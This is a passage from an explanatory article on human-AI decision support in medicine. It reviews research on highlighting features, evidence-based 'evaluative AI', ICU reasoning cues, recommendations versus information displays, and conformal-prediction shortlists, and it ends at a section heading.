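If the algorithm shows the same ten tests for every patient, she guesses 0.2 for each of the other ninety. Her average loss is 0.16 per test, or 14.4 in total. If it instead shows ten of the roughly twenty abnormal results, she still guesses 0.2 for the rest. About ten of those are abnormal, with a loss of 0.64 each, and eighty are normal, with a loss of 0.04 each, so her total loss falls to about 9.6.

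She can do better still if she knows that the algorithm works down a fixed list and stops at the tenth abnormal result. By then it has checked about fifty tests, so the forty it did not display must have been normal. Only the last fifty remain uncertain, and her loss falls to 8. The paper calls a reader who draws this inference sophisticated, and one who takes the displayed values at face value naive.

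A selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones. Suppose a patient has one important result and one trivial result, and the algorithm may show only one of them. The rule can be designed so that showing the trivial result also reveals the important one to readers who know the rule. Those readers learn both results, but a reader who doesn't know the rule has to guess the important result half the time. In the paper's version of this example, if the important result varies over a range nine times as wide as the trivial one's, the naive reader's loss is 41 times what it would be if the algorithm always showed the important result.

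Even a true and relevant fact can make a naive reader's estimate less accurate. In a hypothetical group of patients, a third have only pneumonia, a third have only heart failure and a third have neither. For a patient with neither, the algorithm shows only that pneumonia is absent. The reader then raises her estimate of the chance of heart failure from a third to a half, although the patient does not have it. Her estimate would have been more accurate if the algorithm had shown nothing, or had shown that both conditions were absent.

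The paper therefore advises designers to plan for naive readers. The best rule for them is also easier to compute. If the algorithm shows only a few features, it can try every combination. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

A simulation with 1,521 homes around Minneapolis compared rules for choosing which features to show a naive reader, who had to estimate each home's features and value. The reader's loss was 1 with nothing shown, 0.39 with the same ten features shown for every home, 0.24 with all 43, and 0.16 with ten chosen separately for each home. But the comparison overstates the benefit of highlighting, because the algorithm chose the features that brought the reader's estimates closest to the truth, using the home's actual value, whereas a hospital's algorithm doesn't know the diagnosis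 in advance. The readers were also simulated, so the results are limited evidence of how people would use the display.

The simulation did not include recommendations either. If the person has no information or preferences that the algorithm lacks, an algorithm that sees the whole file can name the best action, and within the model no other output could do better. Suppose a recommendation would be right for 85 patients in 100. Highlighting does better only if the clinician uses facts such as the swollen calf to get more of the other 15 right than she gets wrong among the 85 by combining the features less well than the algorithm does.

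### Testing the clinician's own idea

With highlighting, the algorithm still determines where the clinician looks. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed letting the clinician decide instead. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who help with hard decisions. Bluster announces an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what the person has in mind, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative, but never offers an answer. In Miller's view, most decision software works like Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls that approach "recommend and defend".

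Miller starts from research showing that experts tend to narrow the possibilities by intuition and then look for evidence about each one that remains. He argues that a recommendation gives them something to fix on before they have done this. It also shifts their attention from what explains the patient's symptoms to whether the machine's reasoning is sound. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

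He sketches such a system for skin lesions. The software takes an image and some details about the patient, and puts three of seven possible diagnoses in bold as the likely ones. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen shows that the lesion's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and the fact that it sometimes bleeds support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then test melanoma the same way. The bold type amounts to a shortlist, so the software is not entirely neutral. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that shows evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

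Miller limits the proposal to important, fairly rare decisions for which the person is accountable and has time to explore. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. When he asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, though their answers don't show which friend would help them more.

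One way for software to measure how strongly a finding supports or opposes a diagnosis is the weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the finding's probability if the diagnosis is right divided by its probability if the diagnosis is wrong. A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one opposes it. A swollen calf is three times as common with a clot as without one, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Adding that to the logarithm of the original odds and converting the result to a probability gives the same 25% as before. With several findings, the software can add up the weights as long as the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. Calf swelling and calf pain are not independent in this way, so adding both weights would overstate the case for a clot.

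Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used these weights in the first controlled test of the idea. They asked 302 members of the public to judge from six features whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without an answer.

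| Result | Answer and its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The error score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Showing evidence on every price produced the best score and took no longer, but people still followed the AI into error more than half the time. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and every participant chose that price. Withholding the AI's answer gives little protection if the evidence behind it is misleading.

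A later experiment found no such benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The error score was 0.23 for participants who could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, 0.20 for those with no AI, and 0.17 for those who saw only the AI's estimate. Differences of this size could have been due to chance. Only 63% of the participants with the buttons opened all the evidence for every stranger. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Le and colleagues, whose participants saw some evidence without asking for it.

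Kornowicz calls the AI's output a recommendation, but it was a probability, like the risk score a clinician receives. Kornowicz's participants also had to give a probability, so the AI's number completely answered their question. A doctor choosing a treatment would have more left to decide after seeing the same kind of number.

### Reasoning cues in intensive care

The participants in these experiments were members of the public doing simple tasks. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied doctors who treat sepsis in intensive care, where the right treatment is often unclear. Fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure can save a patient, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and the drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm.

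The researchers followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the clinicians. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four real, complicated patients from a hospital database. Each doctor had an AI display for three patients and none for the fourth. The software found the 100 patients in its records most similar to the one being treated and built eight kinds of cue from them. The researchers included an outright recommendation among the cues to compare it with less direct information.

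| Cue | What the doctors did with it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could detect |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked for further signs to resolve a contradiction |
| Risk of a later event | Felt surer of a plan after a high or low risk; tried a small treatment and watched after a moderate one |
| Difference in risk between plans | Chose between plans they already had in mind, or looked for an explanation if the result surprised them |
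| How often other clinicians took an action | Doubted a plan that few others had followed |
| Whether most clinicians took the same action | Moved towards it, or read a lack of agreement as a sign that several plans were acceptable |
| Mention of a plan | Considered that plan |
| Recommended plan | Accepted it, adapted it or gave reasons for rejecting it |

One patient's record listed heart-valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, although her latest heart scan showed none. Five doctors saw an AI display that flagged the disease as unusual. The flag seemed to favour caution, but it prompted four of them to look for other signs of heart trouble. They concluded that she could tolerate more fluid and chose bolder treatment. None of the six doctors who planned her care without AI gave more than a litre.

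Putting an option on the screen may also steer a doctor's decision, even if the software doesn't recommend it. For a man with too much fluid in his body, every display named fluid-draining drugs somewhere, whether or not it recommended them. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, twelve considered these drugs and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

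The doctors wanted different things from AI depending on how much choice the decision involved. For the first response to suspected sepsis, guidelines and hospital rules already call for prompt antibiotics, fluids and, if needed, drugs to raise blood pressure. One clinician said that a delay was probably much more harmful than treating too heavily at the start. Here the doctors wanted software to confirm that they had followed the protocol rather than offer original suggestions, which were unlikely to change the decision. Some suggested a tool to remind colleagues who had not memorised the protocol. This preference is reasonable if the protocol rests on trials, because departing from it then needs stronger support than a pattern in past records.

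The doctors were more open to new information about how much fluid to give, or when to withdraw treatment from a patient who was slowly recovering. Practice on these questions varied between doctors, and one called the unit "an evidence-free zone". They asked for figures from real patients like their own, but even then, many wanted to form a first impression before seeing any cue.

Figures from similar patients can mislead because doctors give more treatment to sicker people, so untreated patients may survive more often because they were less ill. For two of the four patients, the software rated giving neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs as the most favourable plan, and many doctors rejected this. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any cue led to better treatment. Most displays also combined several cues, so a doctor's reaction to one may have been influenced by the others.

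### Information against instruction

In an experiment published in 1990 as *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some received information about the aircraft's status, some a recommendation and some both. Both kinds of help were useful when correct. When the help was wrong, performance suffered less among people who had received only status information than among those who had received recommendations.

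*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a test of two kinds of aid for pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice on a plane's wings and ice on its tail can require opposite responses, and the pilot may have only seconds to tell which it is. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding. Accurate help of either kind improved the pilots' handling. Inaccurate help of either kind made them do worse than the pilots with no aid, and the harm was greater with the command display, particularly when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

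The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues similarly found that automation failures were most likely to cause harm once a system moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Most of the experiments it covered used students, who are less like clinicians than the pilots in the icing study are.

Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*, compared two ways of wording the same AI advice. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and asked them to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI advice, the man's race and religion made no difference to their choices. The researchers then added advice from a language model that they had biased against Black and Muslim men. Both clinicians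 and non-clinicians called the police more often for Black and Muslim men when the advice was phrased as an instruction, but their decisions remained unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased model's probabilities misled clinicians even though the model recommended no action. The difference may be in how much each output left people to work out. The clinicians had to judge how likely each diagnosis was, and the model gave them those probabilities, whereas participants who saw a flag for violence still had to decide whom to send. If so, information protects people only when it doesn't directly answer the question they face. No experiment has tested that directly. People who discount a biased flag would presumably discount an accurate one too, so they would probably also benefit less from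 accurate flags.

The more recent *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examines how recommendations change people's standards of evidence. The researchers gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI's outputs came from GPT-4, now an old model, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%. Some participants worked alone, some received a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without extra material, and some could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

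The analysis distinguishes between sensitivity (how well people tell yes from no) and the criterion (how much evidence they need before saying yes). A doctor who detects 69% of clots and wrongly suspects a clot in 7% of other patients has the same sensitivity as one who detects 84% and wrongly suspects a clot in 16%, but the second doctor has a lower criterion.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups with recommendations had a lower criterion than people working alone, meaning they said yes on weaker evidence. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ clearly from people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling yes from no, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise does not protect people from the effect of recommendations.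 However, their participants were all members of the public, and a word puzzle is a poor test of professional expertise.

Whether this shift, which they call a hidden bias, does harm depends on the decision. People working alone were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them towards a neutral standard. That would be dangerous when someone is identifying suspects in a criminal case, but it might be an improvement when a doctor orders too few scans for clots.

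### When the AI is the better judge

One objection is that withholding the answer wastes time and, if the AI is more accurate than the person, causes mistakes. The evidence on time mostly supports this. In the word puzzles, people took an average of 48.5 seconds when they explored evidence, compared with 28.9 seconds when they got a plain recommendation. Kornowicz found a smaller gap, 52 seconds against 41, and Le and colleagues found none. A radiologist who spent an extra 20 seconds on each of 100 scans a day would work about 33 minutes longer. The extra time might be acceptable for a few difficult cases but hard to justify for routine ones. Even briefly exploring alternatives could harm a patient who needs antibiotics at once.

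The accuracy part of the objection depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment with house prices, the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Evidence on every price led people to follow fewer wrong answers than a recommendation did, but also to abandon more right ones. In 100 cases with an AI that is right half the time, the rates in the experiment mean about 10 fewer wrong answers followed and 3 more right answers lost. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they mean 2 fewer wrong answers followed and 6 more right answers lost. Above an accuracy of about 76%, people would do better with a recommendation, even if everyone who avoids a wrong answer then finds the right one. These estimates are rough, because people might behave differently with a better AI. But the AI in the other two experiments with the public was right only 70% to 75% of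 the time, so their results are a poor argument for withholding a much better AI's answers.

Two things limit the objection. Giving people a recommendation does not give a hospital the AI's full accuracy, because they don't always follow it. In the trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors with access to GPT-4 still scored well below the model alone. Clinicians also often have information that the AI lacks, whereas participants judging house prices saw the same six features as the model. A hospital could estimate how much this matters by reviewing past cases where the model was wrong and counting how often the clinician had examined or asked about something missing from the record. If this was rare, as it may be for scans that a radiologist reads without meeting the patient, it would be hard to defend withholding an accurate model's answer on grounds of accuracy.

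## Shortlists from which the person must choose

A shortlist is a compromise between giving the person the AI's answer and withholding it. If the AI narrows n options to k, then k measures how much choice the person has left. When k = 1, the AI has made the decision, and when k = n, the person decides as if there were no AI.

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) studied how many options an AI should shortlist to give the best chance of a right final answer when the person must choose from the shortlist. They found that an intermediate number can work better than either a single option, which leaves the decision to the AI, or the full set, which leaves it to the person. This can hold even when the person and the AI are equally accurate.

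### Two imperfect rankings

In their model, the AI and the person each rank all the options, and both make mistakes. The Mallows distribution, a standard model of noisy rankings, determines how likely each ranking is. Each pair of options in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by the same factor, q = exp(−φ), where φ stands for accuracy. A higher φ means a smaller q and fewer mistakes.

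Suppose the breathless man's only possible diagnoses are heart failure, pneumonia and a clot. He has heart failure, and a perfect reading of the evidence would rank the three in that order. If q is 0.5, the weights of the six possible rankings add up to 2.625, and dividing a ranking's weight by that total gives that ranking's probability.

| Ranking | Misordered pairs | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
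| Heart failure, pneumonia, clot | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| Heart failure, clot, pneumonia | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| Pneumonia, heart failure, clot | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| Pneumonia, clot, heart failure | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| Clot, heart failure, pneumonia | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| Clot, pneumonia, heart failure | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

Heart failure comes first in the top two rankings, so the AI alone is right 57.1% of the time (1.5 / 2.625). An equally accurate clinician working alone is right just as often.

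Now let k be 2. The AI drops the diagnosis it ranks last and shows the clinician the other two without revealing their order. She picks whichever she ranks higher. She puts heart failure above pneumonia with probability (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 2.625 = 66.7%, and above a clot with probability (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2.625 = 76.2%.

| The AI's list | How often it occurs | How often she then picks heart failure | Share of all cases |
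|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure and pneumonia | 57.1% | 66.7% | 38.1% |
| Heart failure and clot | 28.6% | 76.2% | 21.8% |
| Pneumonia and clot | 14.3% | Never | 0% |

Together they are right 59.9% of the time. The gain is small because the clinician's new errors offset most of the corrections. In 1,000 such cases, the clinician corrects about 200 of the AI's wrong first choices but replaces about 172 of its right ones with wrong ones. Nobody using only these two rankings could be right more often, not even a statistician who saw both in full.

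Donahue and colleagues prove that a two-item list helps for any number of options, provided that the person and the AI are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. They pair every case in which the clinician corrects the AI with one in which she replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. They do this by swapping heart failure, the correct diagnosis, with the AI's first choice in both rankings. Suppose the AI ranks the clot first, heart failure second and pneumonia third, while the clinician has the correct order of heart failure, pneumonia, clot. She picks heart failure from the AI's top two and corrects its mistake. After the swap, the AI ranks heart failure first and the clot second, while her order is clot, pneumonia, heart failure, so she wrongly picks the clot.

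The swap removes one misordered pair from the AI's ranking, which doubles that ranking's probability, but adds three to the clinician's ranking, which cuts its probability to an eighth. The correction is therefore four times as likely as the matching mistake. With a two-item list, the swap always adds at least one misordered pair to the person's ranking, so no correction is less likely than its matching mistake.

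The benefit disappears quickly as the AI becomes more accurate than the person. By the model's formulas, if a clinician is right 57.1% of the time alone, choosing from a two-item list is more accurate than either partner alone only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 51% and 61%. A weaker AI leaves the right diagnosis off the list too often. An AI that is right 70% of the time would do better alone, because the pair would be right only about 64% of the time. If the clinician were right 70% of the time and the AI 57.1%, the pair would reach 68%. Accuracy therefore matters more in whoever chooses last, but the clinician would still do slightly better alone.

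### Anchoring on the AI's order

These results depend on the clinician forming her own ranking. If she sees the AI's ranked list before she has made up her mind, she may anchor on it, shifting her ranking towards the AI's. In the most extreme version of the model, she takes the AI's ranking as the truth and adds her own random mistakes to it.

A fully anchored clinician given a two-item list keeps the AI's first choice two-thirds of the time and switches to its second choice one-third of the time. The AI ranks heart failure first in 57.1% of cases and second in 28.6%. She is therefore right in 0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.333 = 47.6% of cases, less often than either she or the AI would be alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring makes the pair less accurate than the AI alone, whatever the length of the list and however accurate the person is, because the person adds errors without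 adding information.

Real people presumably fall somewhere in between. In simulations with five options, the person and the AI together could still do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With stronger anchoring, the best list sometimes had only one item. Anchoring is a reason to show the diagnoses in alphabetical order, or to ask the clinician for her own ranking first. Neither measure would make the clinician and the AI fully independent, because both may make the same mistake when they read the same misleading X-ray.

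### Lists that grow when the AI is unsure

A fixed k gives every patient a list of the same length, even though the AI's uncertainty varies from patient to patient. Conformal prediction makes the length depend on that uncertainty, and it works with any model that gives each option a numerical score. The hospital first chooses an acceptable error rate, α. If α is 10%, the lists must contain the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average, a percentage called the coverage.

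Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records were not used to train the model. These patients form the calibration set. For each one, the hospital scores the model's error as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave a 70% chance of pneumonia to a patient who had it, the score is 0.3.

The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. For α = 10%, it uses the 90th score as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. This threshold is a quantile, a value below which a chosen share of the data falls. A new patient's list includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 25% to be listed.

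The breathless man's original probabilities were 55% for heart failure, 30% for pneumonia, 10% for a clot and 5% for anything else. With invented thresholds, his list depends on α like this:

| α | Calibration score used | Threshold | Lowest probability listed | His list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80th | 0.60 | 40% | Heart failure |
| 10% | 90th | 0.75 | 25% | Heart failure, pneumonia |
| 5% | 95th | 0.92 | 8% | Heart failure, pneumonia, clot |

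A lower α makes the lists longer, so they leave out the right answer less often but give the clinician more to do. List length also varies between patients at the same α. At α = 10%, for example, a patient with a 90% probability of heart failure would get a one-item list.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th calibration score, so the true diagnosis is on the list. The argument fails if the population changes, as when a hospital calibrates the system in summer and uses it in a winter wave of pneumonia.

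The coverage is also an average over all patients. By the model's estimates, the two-item list has only an 85% chance of containing this man's diagnosis, although the hospital asked for 90%. Coverage is higher for patients with clearer symptoms, which brings the average up to 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as personalised. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data. Some methods can approximately guarantee it for chosen groups, such as patients over 70, but they need more calibration data.

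### Strict and lenient lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found that people did worse when they could choose an answer outside the shortlist, even though the right answer was sometimes missing from it. They recruited 2,751 people online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs distorted with noise. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a chair or a truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI classifier was right 84.8%.

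Some participants got a strict list built by conformal prediction. Others got a lenient version with an "Other" option that let them give any remaining label. The strict lists led to more correct answers at every value of α that gave competitive results.

With lenient lists, people sometimes found the right answer elsewhere when the list lacked it. More often, they answered wrongly even though the right answer was on the list. This comparison only partly explains the result, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, and a strict rule would not have prevented them. People were probably poor judges of when to leave the list.

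A strict list also limits accuracy. With α at 5%, only about 95% of lists contain the answer, so nobody can be right more often than that. To beat the classifier's 84.8%, people would have to choose correctly from at least 89.3% of the lists that contain the answer (0.848 / 0.95 = 0.893).

The best α depends on how people use the lists, so someone has to find it by trial. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search by assuming that a person who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on any shorter list that still contains it. They call this counterfactual monotonicity. It lets them count a success with five options as a success for those shorter lists too, without testing them on anyone. No experiment can check the assumption directly, because a person who has already seen a picture with one list can't judge it afresh with another. On average, though, people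 did better with shorter lists unless the images were easy. When the researchers scrambled the data to violate the assumption on every image, one version of their search still found an α whose success rate was 3.8% below the best.

### Does a varying length help?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether conformal lists are better than fixed-length lists. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, having registered their main analysis in advance. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. All the lists were lenient, meaning that people could choose a label that wasn't on them.

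| Task | AI's first answer right | Average length of conformal list | People with conformal lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object seen for 0.22 seconds (20 labels) | 83.3% | 1.68 | Beat the AI alone |
| Identify the emotion in an online comment (10 labels) | 67.2% | 2.49 | Did worse than the AI alone |
| Say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to (10 labels) | 91.1% | 1.82 | Did worse than the AI alone |

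People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three-item lists on all three tasks. They were also more accurate than people without help. On the emotion task, for example, people scored 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three-item lists, but the AI alone would have scored 67.2%. On the object task, though, even people without help beat the AI. The trial is therefore good evidence for varying the length of a list, but weaker evidence for giving a person the final choice.

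The lists helped most when they had only one item. A one-item list is a recommendation, and if the person must choose from the list, the AI has decided the case. Part of the benefit of conformal shortlists may therefore come from cases in which they contain a single answer. The US regulator's former preference for lists over single answers offers little guidance on a design that produces a list for some patients and a single answer for others.

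Results with a weaker AI support the same conclusion. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the object task with a model that was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. People with conformal lists did much better with the stronger model, because more of their lists had only one item. The stronger model helped people with three-item lists much less, because they still had to choose from three labels however confident it was.

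Lists did not reliably save time. People with conformal lists were significantly faster only on the task with names. On the emotion task, people without a list were fastest on average. Reading a list and comparing it with one's own idea also takes time.

### A dial from no choice to full choice

Treating a patient, unlike labelling a photograph, involves a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested strict lists in a game that also involves linked decisions. The 1,600 participants each played ten rounds in which they fought a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. At every step they chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire spread at random to neighbouring tiles.

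An AI trained on the game gave every burning tile a value, rescaled to run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The player could choose only tiles whose value was within ε of the best one, though a small random boost sometimes let in a tile just outside that limit. With ε at 0, practically only the tile the AI rated highest remained, and with ε at 1 the player could choose any burning tile. ε limited the gap in value rather than the share of tiles, so at 0.1 the player might have many tiles to choose from if several were almost equally good, but only one if it was clearly the best.

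The AI alone played much better than people alone. People with support did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, they did 29.65% better than people without support and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The best design was therefore close to full automation. Players had a say mainly when the AI rated the options about equally, which limited the damage from a bad choice.

The larger gain is convincing evidence that restriction helped the players. The advantage over the AI was statistically significant but is less certain, because the researchers tried dozens of values of ε and reported the best. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate a small difference. The researchers also call the task a toy game. Even if the 2.31% advantage is accurate, an organisation would have to decide whether it justifies employing somebody to make every choice.

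### Right answers that a strict list rules out

A shortlist that improves diagnoses on average can still leave some patients worse off, and the average is unlikely to satisfy them. A patient suffers counterfactual harm from a shortlist if the clinician would have made the right diagnosis alone but makes a wrong one because of the list. In the example with three diagnoses and equally accurate partners, the clinician alone is right in about 571 of 1,000 cases. With the two-item list, she corrects about 109 of her errors because the list leaves out a wrong diagnosis that she had ranked first. But she gets about 82 other cases wrong because the AI drops heart failure when she would have correctly chosen it. The net gain is about 27 correct diagnoses.

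If counterfactual monotonicity holds, this kind of harm occurs only when the list lacks the right answer, so it can affect at most a share α of patients. The actual share should be lower, since the clinician would have missed some of those diagnoses even without the list. Cresswell and colleagues found that people without help did worse on the items for which the AI's lists were long, which suggests that people and AI often struggle with the same cases. A hospital could reduce the harm by choosing a lower α, but the lists would then be longer and help less with other patients.

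The harm could also fall on the patients for whom a human clinician is most useful. The breathless man's swollen calf, which only the clinician knows about, makes a clot more likely. If a strict list offers only heart failure and pneumonia, she can use that knowledge only to choose between those two. People in the photograph experiment had no such private information, so the success of strict lists there is weak evidence of how they would work at a bedside.

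A shortlist can make an expert more accurate by leaving out the most likely label, though no hospital should use such a list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with three labels whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first label is right, the expert guesses at random among the three. When the second or third is right, she picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first. Given all three labels, she is right 0.4 × 0.333 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 49% of the time. If the list contains only the second and third, she is right whenever either is the answer, because she never confuses the two, and her accuracy rises to 60%.

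The most accurate list therefore leaves out the most likely label. If the labels were diagnoses, every patient with the most common disease would be misdiagnosed. Conformal prediction based on the AI's probabilities would never produce this list, because it adds labels in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues present this as a shortcoming of conformal prediction and propose an algorithm that takes the expert's typical confusions into account. In their simulations, its lists led to more correct answers than conformal lists did. For medicine, the example is a better argument against judging lists by average accuracy alone than against conformal prediction.

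### Which option on the list is likelier?

Hullman and colleagues also object that a conformal list does not show which of its members is more probable, so it is unclear how a person should choose. For the breathless man, a clinician who sees only "heart failure, pneumonia" might treat them as equally likely, even though the model gives heart failure nearly twice the probability. If she had no information beyond what the model used, accurate probabilities would be all she needed for the best decision, and reducing them to a list would discard information.

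A list can still be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. She can identify each treatment's worst result across the listed diagnoses and choose the treatment whose worst result is least bad. For the breathless man, that might mean treating both heart failure and pneumonia. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this rule is best for a cautious person who knows only the list and its coverage. The rule may suit some medical decisions, but a doctor who always followed it would give many patients drugs they didn't need.

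Adding the probabilities could remedy this, but it would also reveal the AI's order and so encourage anchoring. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out both the order and the probabilities. Whether to show the probabilities depends on how the clinician would use them. She should have them if she would combine them with her own evidence, as in the calculation with the swollen calf. But if she would simply take the most probable candidate, an unordered list without probabilities at least makes her compare the candidates. None of the experiments described above compared lists with and without probabilities.

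People also use lists in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which some participants first decided what an image showed and then checked whether their answer was on the list. Others read the list first and looked only for the things on it. The first group judged more independently, but only the second avoided the work of considering every option. A designer who wants both independent judgment and less work may have to accept less of each.

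### How restriction feels

Even an accurate list might make people feel that their work matters less. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and had up to seven seconds after each to choose what the drone should do. They all saw six actions but, depending on their group, could select one, two, four or all six. In the first nine rounds, they could always select the action that saved the drone.

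People with a single available action almost always chose correctly, as the design ensured, and they decided faster. But they felt less autonomous than every other group and found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did. Both gaps grew over the rounds. Their reported motivation did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another in how autonomous they felt or how meaningful they found the task.

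This result favours a short list over a single compulsory answer, because two options seem to preserve much of the feeling of choice. But the session lasted only about 40 minutes, and the AI's list always included the right action until the last round, when no action worked. A clinician who has seen a strict list leave out the right diagnosis might feel much more restricted by the next list.

Among participants who could choose from at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Faas and colleagues see this as a reason to consider motivation when designing AI support. But success may also have made participants feel more autonomous, since they learned after each round whether they had saved the drone.

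### Tests on medical cases

The people in all these experiments were members of the public. Medical researchers have tested lists on stored cases and asked clinicians how they would use them. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would use a list to rule out a dangerous condition before giving a drug that could make it worse, and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on whether a particular disease is on the list, and little on which listed disease is most likely.

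Ordinary conformal lists suit this purpose poorly because they count every omission equally. Leaving out a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, counts the same as leaving out a harmless mole. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, give more weight to errors that could seriously harm a patient. Their system works out the safest action for every possible list of diagnoses. It then penalises any list whose action would be harmful in severe disease, and the penalty rises with the probability that this patient's disease is severe. The output combines a shortlist with a recommended action. For one melanoma, the system listed two skin cancers and recommended urgent referral to a specialist.

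Li and Yu tested the new method on public collections of medical images. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the error to avoid was taking no action on an abnormal image. The comparison method, which had no penalty for harm, made this error in 4.68% of severe cases, and the new method made it in 0.54%. However, the new method tripled the average modelled loss, which scores how unsuitable the chosen actions were across all patients. Always taking the safe action would have more than doubled that loss again. Five clinicians helped set the loss values, but no clinician chose from the lists, so the results do not show how doctors would use them.

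The study also shows how much data it takes to show that a list is safe for patients with a rare disease. The skin images used to check safety included 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, and the system made no harmful errors on them. After correcting for the many versions they had tested, Li and Yu could conclude only that the true error rate was below 21.6%, so they did not certify that it was under 5%. Even a test of a single version would have needed at least 59 cases without an error to establish a rate under 5% with 95% confidence.

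## Recommendations a clinician can refuse or adjust

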